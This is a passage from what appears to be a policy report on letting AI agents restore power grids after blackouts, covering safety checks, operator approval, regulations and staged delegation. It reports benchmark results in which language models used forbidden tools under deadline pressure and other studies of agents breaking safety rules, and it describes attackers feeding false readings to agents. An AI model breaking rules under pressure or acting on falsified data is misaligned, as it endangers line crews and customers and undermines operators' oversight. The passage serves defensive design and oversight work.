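Xia's results come from one simulated feeder that has power throughout. Customer meters usually draw power from the line they measure, so most can't report when the feeder is dead. Even after power returns, they may need time to restart and reconnect to the utility's communications network. The method may therefore be unavailable when an agent has to decide whether to energize the feeder.

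The check is also weaker when only a few meters work. In Xia's test, it approved 19% of unsafe requests with one meter, 3% with four and 0.2% with sixteen. If no meters work, the utility must either use a check based on shared evidence or stop approving actions automatically. If it stops automatic approvals, the agent can still propose steps, but a person has to find another source of evidence for each one.

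The claims that need testing are also different. Xia's check tests customer voltages, while a restoration depends on such facts as whether a breaker is open and how much output a generator has in reserve. Other sources can supply some of these facts without using SCADA:

| Proposed step | Claim to test | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Energize a dead line | The breaker at its far end is open | A crew member looks at the breaker |
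| Reconnect a block of customers | The generator holding the frequency has enough spare output | Plant staff read their own instruments and report by phone |
| Join two islands | Their voltages are in step | The synchronizer at the breaker |
| Let solar inverters on a restored feeder export more | Customer voltages have room to rise | Customer meters that have come back |

A crew can still make the same mistake as the agent, for example if both use a diagram that mislabels two breakers. The crew should therefore report the number on the equipment as well as its position. Sending a crew also takes time, so it makes sense only for steps that could black out an island.

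Operators can try some recovery steps on a small scale first. A generator can raise its output a little at a time, and an operator can reconnect a small block of load before a large one. A grid-forming inverter can raise the voltage on a dead line gradually, which gives the operator time to stop if the response looks wrong. But a breaker can't be partly closed, so an operator who uses one to energize a long transmission line has to be sure of the evidence beforehand.

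Once the first customers have power, the agent could have time to read their meters between steps, because reading meters on demand takes minutes and operators may leave half an hour between restoring blocks. The agent could use readings from a restored block to test its next step there, but they would be of little use for testing a step on a neighboring feeder that still has no power.

### What a steady-state check can't detect

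Even with perfect data, a check can approve a step that collapses an island. A power-flow calculation finds the conditions after the grid has settled, but not how the grid gets there. Virginillo, Derviškadić and Paolone (2025), in *OPF-Based Optimal Power System Network Restoration Considering Frequency Dynamics*, show the difference on a nine-bus transmission grid. They first used a program to find the order of steps that supplied the most energy within the steady-state limits.

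The program began by connecting three blocks of 41.7 MW each to a single generator with a limit of 200 MW. The total was 125 MW, so a steady-state check would have approved every block. When the researchers simulated the frequency over time, this sequence took it below their limit of 48 Hz, a level at which relays may disconnect customers. With this generator's inertia constant of 4.5 seconds, the formula used earlier gives an initial fall for each block of

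50 × 41.7/(2 × 4.5 × 200) ≈ 1.2 Hz per second.

When Virginillo and colleagues added the frequency limits to the planning program, it produced a plan that connected three smaller blocks of 30 MW, then started a second generator before connecting the larger ones. The new plan also ran the island at about 51 Hz, so that each dip began from a higher frequency. A steady-state check can't distinguish the two plans because its calculation doesn't include frequency.

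On a grid of only nine buses, finding the better plan took 12.3 hours, compared with 2.4 seconds for the steady-state version. A check would be faster because it only has to simulate one proposed step, not search for the best order. The simulation also left out voltage and cold load pickup. With the average cold load surge, each 41.7 MW block would initially draw about 68 MW, so the real dip could be deeper.

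A steady-state check also can't detect the hazard of joining two islands that are out of phase. The calculation assumes that both sides are already synchronized, so it gives the same result whether the phase angle between them was zero or 180 degrees when the breaker closed. The agent still needs a working synchronizer at the breaker, even if the action passes the check.

A steady-state check also misses transformer inrush current, which is over by the time the grid settles but may be more than a grid-forming inverter can supply. *Model Predictive Black Start for Dynamic Formation of DER-Led Microgrids* deals with this by temporarily lowering the inverter's voltage and removing high-risk switching steps from the planner's options.

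Other problems develop over minutes. The feeder with 3 MW of rooftop solar in the earlier example draws about 11.4 MW from the grid at reconnection, but only 4 MW once the surge dies down and the solar inverters restart. Simulating the 11.4 MW load tests whether the generators and lines can carry the peak, but the program also has to simulate the 4 MW load to check whether voltage will be too high later and whether the generators can run at such a low output.

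A series of actions that are each safe can also block the rest of the recovery. Suppose an island has 10 MW to spare and the agent reconnects two blocks of housing that draw 4 MW each, including the surge. Both actions pass the check, but only 2 MW remains, and the next power plant needs 5 MW to start its pumps. Rafy's check would miss this because it tests one command at a time. Chowdhury and Li's check tests plans of three to six actions, so it could reveal the problem, but only if starting the plant is one of those actions and the simulation includes the power its pumps need.

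## Should a human approve every step?

Requiring an operator to approve every step can slow a restoration, and a tired or deceived operator may still approve a harmful step. But an operator can phone a substation, or may know that a crew is still working on a line, and an agent acting alone lacks that safeguard. Approval is therefore much more useful for some steps than for others.

### Which actions are too fast for approval?

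Relays act in fractions of a second, and governors and automatic load shedding act in seconds. No operator could approve these actions in time, so utilities already leave them to equipment with fixed settings. The voltage collapse in Spain was also too fast for operators who switched shunt reactors by hand. But an automatic control that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a limit can react quickly enough, so the collapse isn't a reason to give an AI agent more authority.

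Restoration switching takes minutes. Early in restoration, an agent can propose the next block of load while the surge from the last one dies down, so a three-minute review may add no delay. AI4REALNET warns that conventional control-room tools can be too slow for some real-time decisions, such as changing how lines connect at a substation. That is a reason to speed up the calculations, and an operator can still approve the result.

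Speed matters more for everyday feeder faults, but even there, total customer-minutes without power differed fairly little between automatic and operator-validated switching in the Department of Energy's figures.

### The case for letting an agent act alone

Operators are under the most strain late in a restoration, when there is enough generation to reconnect many feeders at once. Suppose a utility has 300 feeders left, each needs six switching steps, and an operator takes three minutes to review a step. The reviews would take 90 hours of work, or 18 hours for a team of five. If operators approved one plan per feeder instead, the same team would finish in three hours, assuming a plan took no longer to review than a step.

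Control rooms may not have five operators to spare. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) describes staff shortages in German control centers. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) adds that expert operators have growing workloads and little time to train newcomers. But both propose assistants that help people analyze the grid, not agents that replace human approval. Fraunhofer's GridCompanion, the tool in the VDE dialog article, doesn't interfere with grid operations.

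The argument against requiring approval for every step is stronger when a control room loses contact with the field. An agent on a computer inside a substation could still start a local microgrid for a hospital, but nobody could approve its steps. Waiting would leave the hospital on its backup generator and run down the substation's batteries. But the same failure may also cut the agent off from neighboring substations and crews, so it would have to act unsupervised when it has the least information. An operator could reduce this problem by approving a plan for that one microgrid beforehand, on condition that the switches connecting it to the rest of the grid stay open.

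Letting the agent act unless someone vetoes the step works badly during grid recovery. An operator who doesn't object may agree, be on the phone, or have lost the screen that shows the warning. The agent can't tell which, so it would treat a communications failure as consent.

### What can an operator add?

A second opinion is most valuable before a step that is hard to undo, such as one that could trip an island's only generator.

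Operators may also know things that no sensor measures, such as that floodwater is approaching a substation or that a particular breaker sticks in cold weather. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes how operators at TenneT, a Dutch and German transmission company, direct individual switching actions by telephone and coordinate plans with colleagues in substations and at other companies. It also notes that an operator can communicate with only a limited number of people at once. An operator who has to approve hundreds of steps may not have time for the calls that would inform those approvals.

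Accountability is another reason to involve a person. AI4REALNET holds that people remain accountable for decisions about critical infrastructure even as AI becomes essential for supporting them. But giving an operator ten seconds to approve a complicated step makes them responsible for an outcome they can't really control.

### When is approval worth the delay?

Suppose that approval delays a step by t hours, that the step has a probability q of being harmful, and that a harmful step adds L hours to the outage. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is qL. If an operator reviews the step and catches a share d of the harmful ones, the expected loss is t + q(1 − d)L. Approval is worth the delay when

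q·d·L > t

With a delay of three minutes (t = 0.05 hours), L = 6 and d = 0.5, the threshold is q = 0.05/(0.5 × 6) = 1.7%, or about one harmful step in 60. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured q or d for a restoration agent.

The formula assumes that the delay and the mistake affect the same customers. If a step reconnects 500 customers but a mistake would black out 5,000 for six hours, L has to be ten times as large, and the threshold falls to 0.17%.

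| Case | q | d | L (hours) | Outage avoided, q·d·L (hours) | Delay, t (hours) | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 1% | 0.5 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.05 | No |
| A mistake would black out ten times as many customers | 1% | 0.5 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Attack, and the operator sees the same false data | 10% | 0.05 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.05 | No |
| Attack, and the operator phones the substation | 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.15 | Yes |

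An attack makes harmful steps more likely, but the operator catches a smaller share of them if the false data also appear on the operator's screen. In the third row, harmful steps are ten times more likely than in the first (q), but the operator is ten times less likely to catch each one (d), so approval avoids no more outage. A phone call takes three times as long but gives the operator evidence that the attacker may not control.

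Reviewing steps faster doesn't solve the problem either. If an operator spends only 30 seconds on each step and d falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the threshold rises from 1.7% to 2.8%, so the quick review is harder to justify than the careful one.

The formula also leaves out safe steps that the operator wrongly rejects. If operators rejected 2% of safe steps and each rejection added an hour's delay, the threshold in the first example would rise from 1.7% to about 2.3%. But when the operator can review a step while the grid has to wait anyway, t is close to zero and approval is worthwhile even if d is small.

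### Do people catch bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite contrary evidence. Flight crews in a 1999 study followed automated recommendations that they wouldn't have made themselves, and they cross-checked less when the automation was present, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The same work warns that people who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping when there are too many, and that people who only monitor a system become less vigilant over time.

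*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. If grid operators caught harmful steps at those lower rates, the threshold for the three-minute review would be 4.2% for inexperienced operators and 1.8% for experienced ones.

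A grid operator's work differs from reading mammograms, and the operator can often get a second measurement. Other evidence is also more mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did work that matched their real jobs, and all four studies that didn't find it had such participants. This suggests that trained operators would do better than many laboratory results imply. But the survey also notes that bias may increase when people have to predict an outcome, as operators do when they judge a restoration step.

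Even experts can defer to wrong advice when it sounds convincing. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized study in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias, relying on the model even when it was wrong. Precise numbers can also mislead. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability shown to two decimal places may look more certain than the data behind it. An agent that predicts a voltage of 104.83% from an hour-old reading would give the same false impression of certainty.

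Operators can also fail by doing nothing. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes following a wrong recommendation from failing to act because the automation gave no warning. During a restoration, an operator who waits for the agent to raise an alarm might overlook a rising voltage. Requiring approval for the agent's steps doesn't prevent this, because the agent hasn't proposed a step to review.

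### Advice in real control rooms

One of the first AI tools in a transmission control room is GridOptions at TenneT, which suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as leaving the operator in full control. It presents evidence for and against several options, so the operator has to compare them rather than accept or reject a single recommendation. The paper says this reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the tool, but it doesn't report how many bad options operators catch.

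Koster and colleagues observed senior and regional operators at work during two sessions in TenneT's control room and asked them to think aloud. As decisions got closer to real time, forecasts became less uncertain, but the operators had less time. They therefore designed a faster way of working for sudden outages. The operator first limits the search, for example to one region and a calculation time under five minutes, and then chooses among the plans that the software finds. The operator thus helps form the plan, which may help more than just approving a finished one. Koster and colleagues haven't tested whether this design improves decisions.

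Both studies concern overloaded lines on a working grid. Operators normally have a clearer picture by the time a decision becomes urgent, but during a restoration they may have to decide quickly while uncertainty is still high. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, AI4REALNET has developed protocols to measure operators' workload and trust when they work with AI. To test restoration, researchers would also need to include harmful proposals and count how many the operators reject.

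### Losing the skill to take over

Approving each step may not keep operators in practice at restoring a grid themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a surgeon who repeatedly accepts recommendations can become a passive confirmer. A trainee who follows prompts at every step may complete an operation without understanding how to handle a failure. Similarly, an operator who has approved hundreds of restoration steps but never planned one might not know how to continue alone if the agent's computer loses power.

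The surgical review suggests testing whether people still perform well after the guidance stops. A utility could do this in a simulator by switching the agent off halfway through an exercise, without telling the operators when. Software can also help people learn. Picault and Goubet suggest that an agent connected to several simulation programs could let trainees explore how a grid behaves before they have mastered each program. Whether this builds or replaces skill probably depends on whether the trainee or the agent has to explain the next step.

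### Would an agent keep to the rules under pressure?

Restoring a grid puts pressure on an agent as well as on operators. Customers are waiting, batteries are running down, and a request for approval may get no reply. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested how language models behave in comparable situations, although none of the tests involved a power grid.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and the ability of AI systems to copy or spread themselves. Each scenario offers a safe tool and one that the instructions forbid. The instructions describe the harm the forbidden tool would do, but also say that either tool can complete the task. Every valid call to the safe tool then returns an error that isn't the model's fault. Meanwhile, up to 12 messages put increasing pressure on the model, such as a closer deadline or scarcer computing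 resources.

On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. Under pressure, the rates ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 3.7% to 77.8%, so a utility that tested a model only without pressure could badly underestimate the risk. The violations generally didn't come from misunderstanding the rule, since the models answered more than 99% of the time that they weren't allowed to use the tool. A common capability score was also a poor predictor of forbidden tool use, with a correlation of only about 0.10.

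The tools' names also mattered. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but kept the warnings, the average rose to 64.2%. A restoration agent might similarly be more likely to use a command called "fast restore" than one called "skip approval", even if both do the same thing.

These figures don't predict how often a restoration agent would break a rule. The safe tool never works, so a model can finish the task only by doing something forbidden, whereas an operator who misses one request for approval will usually answer a later one. The tools were simulated, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. The models also had more chances to make a forbidden call under pressure, because a single call counts and a model has at most 12 turns before the first pressure message but up to 156 in a full run. Some of the increase could therefore come from repeated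 failure and extra time. Still, for some models more than 90% of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had an effect.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) found that every model it tested broke some safety rule in simulated economies. As performance targets rose, some models broke a rule they had obeyed at first, while others continued to comply. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) argues that deadlines, small budgets or unreliable tools can pressure an agent to break a rule even when nobody urges it to. These findings strengthen the case for having the control system enforce human approval.

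### Can a wider choice of actions make a grid worse?

In the RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens as more participants in a grid adopt AI. The paper's "operators" are power generators and load aggregators (companies that supply groups of customers), not control-room staff.

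Each player tries to increase its own payoff by changing how much power it produces or takes. A large penalty applies when total production and consumption don't match. At each step, the program picks one player at random to change its choice, unless a communications failure has cut that player off. Players occasionally make poor choices. Tapia and colleagues let players with AI consider every option but limited the others to options close to their current one. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of AI adoption.

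With three AI-equipped generators and three AI-equipped aggregators, the grid quickly reached its best overall result and stayed fairly stable. With six or more of each, more runs fell into a much worse state and rarely recovered. This happened because a player with the full range of options can make a mistake too large for the others to offset. A small range limits a player to small mistakes, which the next player can correct.

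This decline did not come from giving AI-equipped players faster decisions, more reliable communications or a better chance of picking the best option. When Tapia and colleagues restricted every player to nearby options, the runs settled into a stable state with about a fifth of the loss in the worst state. That was still roughly 60 times the loss in the best runs, so limiting the choices also has a drawback.

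The result is easy to overstate. The model doesn't represent understanding or confusion, although RAND's public summary says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the unexpected moves. The model also gives AI-equipped players the same abilities that every player had in the original version, which Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce. Their own version sometimes fell into the bad state as well. It would be equally accurate to say that adding cautious players made the grid more stable. The working paper hasn't been formally peer reviewed, and its model doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures.

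RAND recommends having humans oversee AI or limiting it to less critical roles. The simulation includes no human overseer, so it doesn't test oversight. It better supports limiting the size of an agent's actions. For example, a restoration agent could reconnect blocks of up to 2 MW on its own and ask an operator about larger ones.

### When a crew is on the line

Calculating outage hours can't settle whether to energize a line that someone may be touching, because there is no acceptable way to trade a worker's life for faster restoration.

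Before working on a dead line, a crew normally disconnects it from every source of power, locks or tags the switches, tests that the line is dead, and grounds the wires. The control room keeps the line out of service until the crew leader reports that everyone is clear and the grounding connections have been removed.

Suppose a crew is repairing a section of a feeder after a blackout and has told an operator by phone, but the operator hasn't yet entered this in the system. The agent finds a section without power, 800 customers waiting, and a switch it can close, so it closes the switch. The step would pass a power-flow check, because the voltages and currents would stay within their limits and the grid model doesn't show where crews are working.

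If the crew has grounded the wires, the current flows to the ground and a relay opens the breaker, but the fault can still injure or kill someone. If the crew hasn't grounded the wires yet, or has just removed the grounding, the line can become live without tripping a relay.

Local generation can also endanger line crews. If an agent starts a microgrid from batteries or solar panels, power can reach the line from the customers' side, and the transformers that normally lower the voltage will raise it to thousands of volts. Disconnecting only the substation would not protect a crew from this power. It also becomes harder for crews to know where power might come from as an agent starts more microgrids.

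Approval on a screen doesn't help if the operator relies on the same incomplete record as the agent. The operator has to speak to the person in charge of the crew and confirm which section is clear. Until then, a lock on the switch or a setting that disables remote control can block a command from an agent, an intruder or a mistaken operator. The crew needs this protection at every point where power could enter. If the operator can't reach the crew, the line has to stay dead, even if a hospital needs the power.

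## What do the rules allow, and how could authority be delegated in stages?

North American and European rules require grid companies to write restoration plans, test power plants and train people. They don't specify whether software may choose or carry out a switching step, so a utility that wants to delegate restoration has to set most of the limits itself.

### North American restoration standards

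NERC's standards are mandatory for the companies that run the transmission grid. *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (EOP-005-3) requires each transmission operator to have a restoration plan approved by its reliability coordinator, an organization that oversees the grid across a wide area. The plan has to identify the black-start plants, the lines from them to the next plants, and the voltage and frequency limits during restoration.

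| Duty | Minimum under EOP-005-3 |
|---|---|
| Verify that the plan works | Every five years |
| Test each black-start plant | Every three years |
| Train control-room operators in restoration | Every year |
| Train black-start plant staff, and field crews with special restoration tasks | Two hours every two years |

For the five-year verification, a company can analyze real events, test its plan, or run both steady-state and dynamic simulations. An agent that invents a new sequence during a blackout departs from the verified plan, even if each step passes a power-flow check. An operator who improvises also departs from it, but usually with a few changes rather than a whole new sequence.

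The standard doesn't mention AI. It covers only the part of restoration when frequency and voltage determine which customers get power back next. Much of the later feeder-by-feeder work, where approving every step would take the most staff time, falls outside it.

A companion standard, NERC's *System Restoration Coordination*, requires the reliability coordinator to have a plan for its whole area and transmission operators to join the drills the coordinator requests. A third standard, PER-003, requires companies to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. A program can't hold that certificate, but PER-003 doesn't require the certified person to approve each action, and relays have always acted without approval. These standards therefore don't forbid an agent from acting alone or set conditions for doing so.

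### Cybersecurity standards

NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards control access to the computers that run the transmission grid. They don't mention AI because NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI was common, according to *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, a February 2026 opinion column by Tom Alrich in Energy Central. The standards reserve access for people who have had a background check and training. Alrich opposes giving that access to an agent because he thinks nobody can audit a language model well enough to know what it will do. He sees no problem under the standards if a model only advises an authorized person, because they apply to systems that can affect the grid within 15 minutes.

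This is Alrich's interpretation, not an official ruling. The 15-minute argument seems weak for restoration because an operator could accept bad advice after a three-minute review and black out an island a minute later. Alrich also asks for 100% certainty that an agent will never cause harm, which no human operator could offer either. His concern about auditing is stronger, because a utility needs to be able to predict what an agent will do before giving it switching credentials.

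The standards don't mention AI, but they don't ban it either. FERC says they set the required results and let each company choose the technology. Regulators have also updated them for newer technology. A FERC rule that took effect on May 26, 2026 allows for virtualization, which runs several separate virtual computers on one machine. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* reports that the commission also approved intrusion detection and new password rules for low-impact systems, which previously had the lightest requirements. A new version of the standard on communications between control centers took effect on July 1, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), but securing those communications doesn't help if an intruder falsified a reading before it was sent.

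*Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists AI among the new risks that NERC is comparing with its existing standards. The American Public Power Association quotes a NERC vice president as saying that a growing share of grid equipment falls outside the stricter CIP requirements. The roadmap's proposals include wider use of multi-factor authentication and better protection for data that cross public networks.

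The AI-related standards that advanced furthest in 2026 cover data centers as electricity customers, not software that operates the grid. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) describes a July order that gives NERC until the end of the year to file standards for large computing loads, including AI data centers. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the proposed rules passed their final ballot by mid-October and would apply to loads of at least 50 MW. NERC's board and federal regulators still had to approve them. The rules matter for restoration because a data center can change its demand almost instantly, and 50 MW is more than nine times the shortfall in the earlier cold load example.

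### European rules

The European Union's network code on emergency and restoration, Commission Regulation 2017/2196, also places its duties on companies and has no rules for AI. Each transmission operator has to write a restoration plan. During a restoration, one operator may act as frequency leader and manage the frequency for all the areas that have joined together. The code also requires substations that are essential to the plan to keep working for at least 24 hours without their main power supply, so an eight-hour battery alone would not be enough.

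Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity as a high-risk use. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for Annex III uses to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A restoration agent that counts as a safety component would therefore have to comply from that date.

It's less clear whether an agent would count as a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, which fits an agent that closes breakers. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. An offline planning tool might not meet either description if engineers check its output. If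 an agent does count, the Act requires robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight, including a way to interrupt the system, but it doesn't require a person to approve every step.

### Official guidance on AI in control systems

The most specific official advice comes from nine security agencies in seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and Australian partners. Their voluntary guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, and warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

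CISA prefers designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back in. An agent can still give advice under this design, because an operator can read its plan on another screen and enter the commands. To send commands itself, the agent needs a path into the control network, and an intruder could use that path too. Letting the agent act on its own plan therefore means changing the utility's network as well as the agent's permissions.

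The guidance also tells utilities to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, and to test on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic equipment, and only then in operation. It doesn't say how many errors are acceptable at each point, and none of it is specific to restoration.

### Who answers for a wrong step?

NERC holds companies responsible for meeting its standards. According to FERC, it registers the users, owners and operators that perform specified functions on the grid. Since a registered company chooses its own methods, it would probably still be responsible for a violation if its software chose the action that caused it. The software supplier normally isn't registered, so its obligations depend mostly on its contract and liability law. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers defective software, including AI, sold from December 9, 2026, if it injures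 someone or damages private property.

CISA recommends that utilities buy AI under contracts that let the operator switch AI features off and require the supplier to report signs that its AI gives improper advice. It also recommends recording the AI's actions under a separate identity. If an agent uses an operator's login instead, investigators may not be able to tell whether the agent or the operator opened a breaker, and the operator could be blamed for a command they never saw.

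Assigning responsibility within the utility is harder. An operator who approves a step after checking independent evidence can reasonably be held responsible for that decision. If managers let an agent act alone, they should be responsible for the limits they set, because the operator on duty has no chance to stop it.

### Rehearsing a black start under attack

The best-known rehearsal of grid restoration during a cyberattack was RADICS, a program that DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran from 2016 to 2020. It ended before language-model agents existed in their present form. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes seven exercises using small working substations on Plum Island, New York. Each mock utility had to start the next until power reached a critical site. Volunteers from real utilities worked with the researchers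 while a red team of specialists playing the attackers tried to stop them.

The exercises became harder over time. In one that CyberScoop describes, two mock utilities restarted their grids from a generator, one substation at a time, and had to synchronize with each other during new attacks. According to E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test*, the lines were live at 13.2 kilovolts and the organizers deliberately pushed the tools until they failed. The last exercise had three utilities, and some participants worked remotely because of the pandemic.

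False information was a central problem. Walter Weiss, who managed the program, gave the example of a dead substation that appears to have power, so nobody tries to restore it. A restoration agent could make the same mistake. The researchers therefore developed tools that measured the state of the grid independently, and emergency networks that the attackers couldn't reach. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* describes how an association of rural utilities tested sensors that keep working when the grid's normal communications are down. The article warns that a real recovery might have to start without power, phones or the internet.

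Researchers operated the tools in the earlier exercises, but utility staff and the National Guard took over in the last one. Weiss said that a tool only its developers can use isn't relevant to operations. Repeated exercises also helped one team improve a sensor that monitored a grid controller's radio emissions to detect unexpected software. The sensor was neither rugged nor accurate enough at its first exercise, but by the last one it was supplying useful alerts.

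DARPA says the final exercise proved that the tools can catch threats, but it gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or restoration times. The tools also gave people information rather than choosing switching steps for them. RADICS is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would pass such a test, though it is good evidence about how to run one. The Department of Energy developed the exercise into Liberty Eclipse, a training program for utilities, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

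### Delegating in stages

None of these rules sets out stages for handing restoration over to software. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, is preparing a framework that includes autonomy levels, and NERC is a founding member of the initiative. In the meantime, a utility could start by delegating tasks where mistakes would do the least harm.

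Delegation could begin with planning, before any blackout. Suppose a restoration plan uses 20 lines. There are 20 ways to lose one line and 190 ways to lose two, so at five minutes each, an agent could simulate all 210 cases in 17.5 hours. Virginillo and colleagues' 12.3-hour search for a plan that kept frequency within limits would also be fast enough at this stage. Engineers would still have to check any revised plan, and the reliability coordinator would have to approve the changes. Delegating planning also puts confidentiality at risk, because the agent would need network diagrams and operating sequences, which CISA warns remain valuable to attackers for a long time.

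The agent could then give advice during the drills that operators already attend. Trainers would record how many of its proposals were harmful, plant some harmful ones of their own, and count how many the operators accepted. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans similar tests of its AI tools for operators. But the agent would take up scarce drill time, and operators would also need to run part of each drill without it.

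Next, the utility could let the agent take single steps on a local feeder without approval. NSTAR offers field evidence for this stage. It ran its switching schemes with operator validation before letting them act alone, but they followed fixed rules, so their record doesn't carry over to a learning agent. The utility could limit the agent to connecting small blocks to a strong neighboring feeder, where an operator can quickly reverse a mistake. If a mistake adds half an hour to an outage instead of six hours, then by the earlier approval formula a three-minute review is worth the delay only if more than 20% of steps are harmful, up from 1.7%. This calculation doesn't apply where a crew may be working, since reopening a switch can't undo an injury.

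Larger steps, such as energizing a long transmission line or starting a new island, should require a measurement that the attacker is unlikely to control. No field evidence supports letting a learning agent take these steps alone. The measurements also slow recovery. If a plan has 12 such steps and each waits 20 minutes for a crew, checking adds four hours. Sending several crews ahead would reduce the delay, but a utility rebuilding a whole region may not have them.

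### When should an agent lose authority?

Authority should fall automatically and rise only when a person restores it. The following limits would suit an agent that had been acting alone on local feeders:

| Warning sign | What the agent may still do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| It loses contact with the control room | Prepare equipment, but close no switches | Staff on site follow the printed plan |
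| More meters are missing than in any test | Advise on areas that still have enough meters | Operators collect readings by phone |
| Two independent readings disagree | Nothing in the affected area | A crew checks the equipment |
| Two steps in a row give unexpected voltages | Advise only | Engineers correct the grid model |
| Operators suspect an intrusion | Advise only, using devices that staff have checked | Security staff cancel its credentials |

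A command to stop may not reach an agent that has lost contact, so its permission can expire after 15 minutes unless an operator renews it. Under the earlier limit of one reconnection every ten minutes, the agent can make at most two reconnections after the last renewal. A shorter period would limit the agent further but interrupt operators more often. The switching equipment has to enforce the expiry with its own clock, since a compromised agent could ignore the deadline.

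An attacker could also trigger these limits on purpose, for example by making two meters disagree. That would slow the restoration but wouldn't close the wrong breaker. The attack is still serious if the utility can't continue without the agent.

### Recovering without the agent

The fallback has to be local, because the control room and the internet may both be unavailable. NERC already requires a copy of the restoration plan in the main and backup control rooms. If an agent has revised the plan, the utility also needs a printed version that a person can follow. Field crews need practice with it, and the required two hours every two years is very little for people who may have to operate a substation alone. Most of the utilities FERC studied had never rehearsed a restoration without SCADA.

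Canceling the agent's credentials works only if the cancellation reaches the equipment. Credentials that expire by themselves avoid this problem. A switch inside the substation that turns off remote control is simpler still, but someone has to travel there to use it, and it blocks the operators as well as the agent.

After an intrusion, the utility also has to decide which devices to trust again. Staff can isolate a substation, compare the settings of its relays and controllers with a protected copy, reinstall anything that differs, and issue new credentials before reconnecting it. The copy must date from before the intrusion, which may have begun months earlier. DARPA found that grid devices had no built-in way to extract evidence of an attack and were difficult to remove for examination. A team led by SRI International was designing a port that would let authorized staff inspect a device's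 memory on site. Until staff can inspect a device, they may have to replace it or operate the breaker by hand.

Utilities also need to rebuild the grid model. In 2021, DARPA said that doing this by hand, without their normal software, could take weeks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a prototype called SUGAR that does it in seconds or minutes on a laptop. Operators could use a laptop stored offline to check power flows without the agent, but the result would still depend on the breaker positions that crews reported.

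### What would justify more authority?

A useful test has to combine corrupted data, missing data and an attacker who adapts. The false readings should be consistent with one another and reach both the agent and its checker. Groups of meters should fail together as substation batteries run down. A red team should see how the agent responds and change its attack, as the attackers on Plum Island could. The score should also count safe steps the agent refuses, since an attacker may only want to delay restoration.

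The US Department of Energy opened two testbeds in 2026 that could host parts of such a test. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes Mjölnir, where utilities can upload an AI model and attack it to see how it behaves when something fails or an intruder takes control. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, which extends this to language models and agents. Its users can change one element at a time, such as the agent's instructions or tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario harder until the agent fails. For a restoration agent, they might remove 10% of the meters, then 20%, and continue from there. Neither announcement gives results or mentions restoration scenarios. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical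 Infrastructure* describes another project, STAISYS, that tests AI in simulated energy infrastructure.

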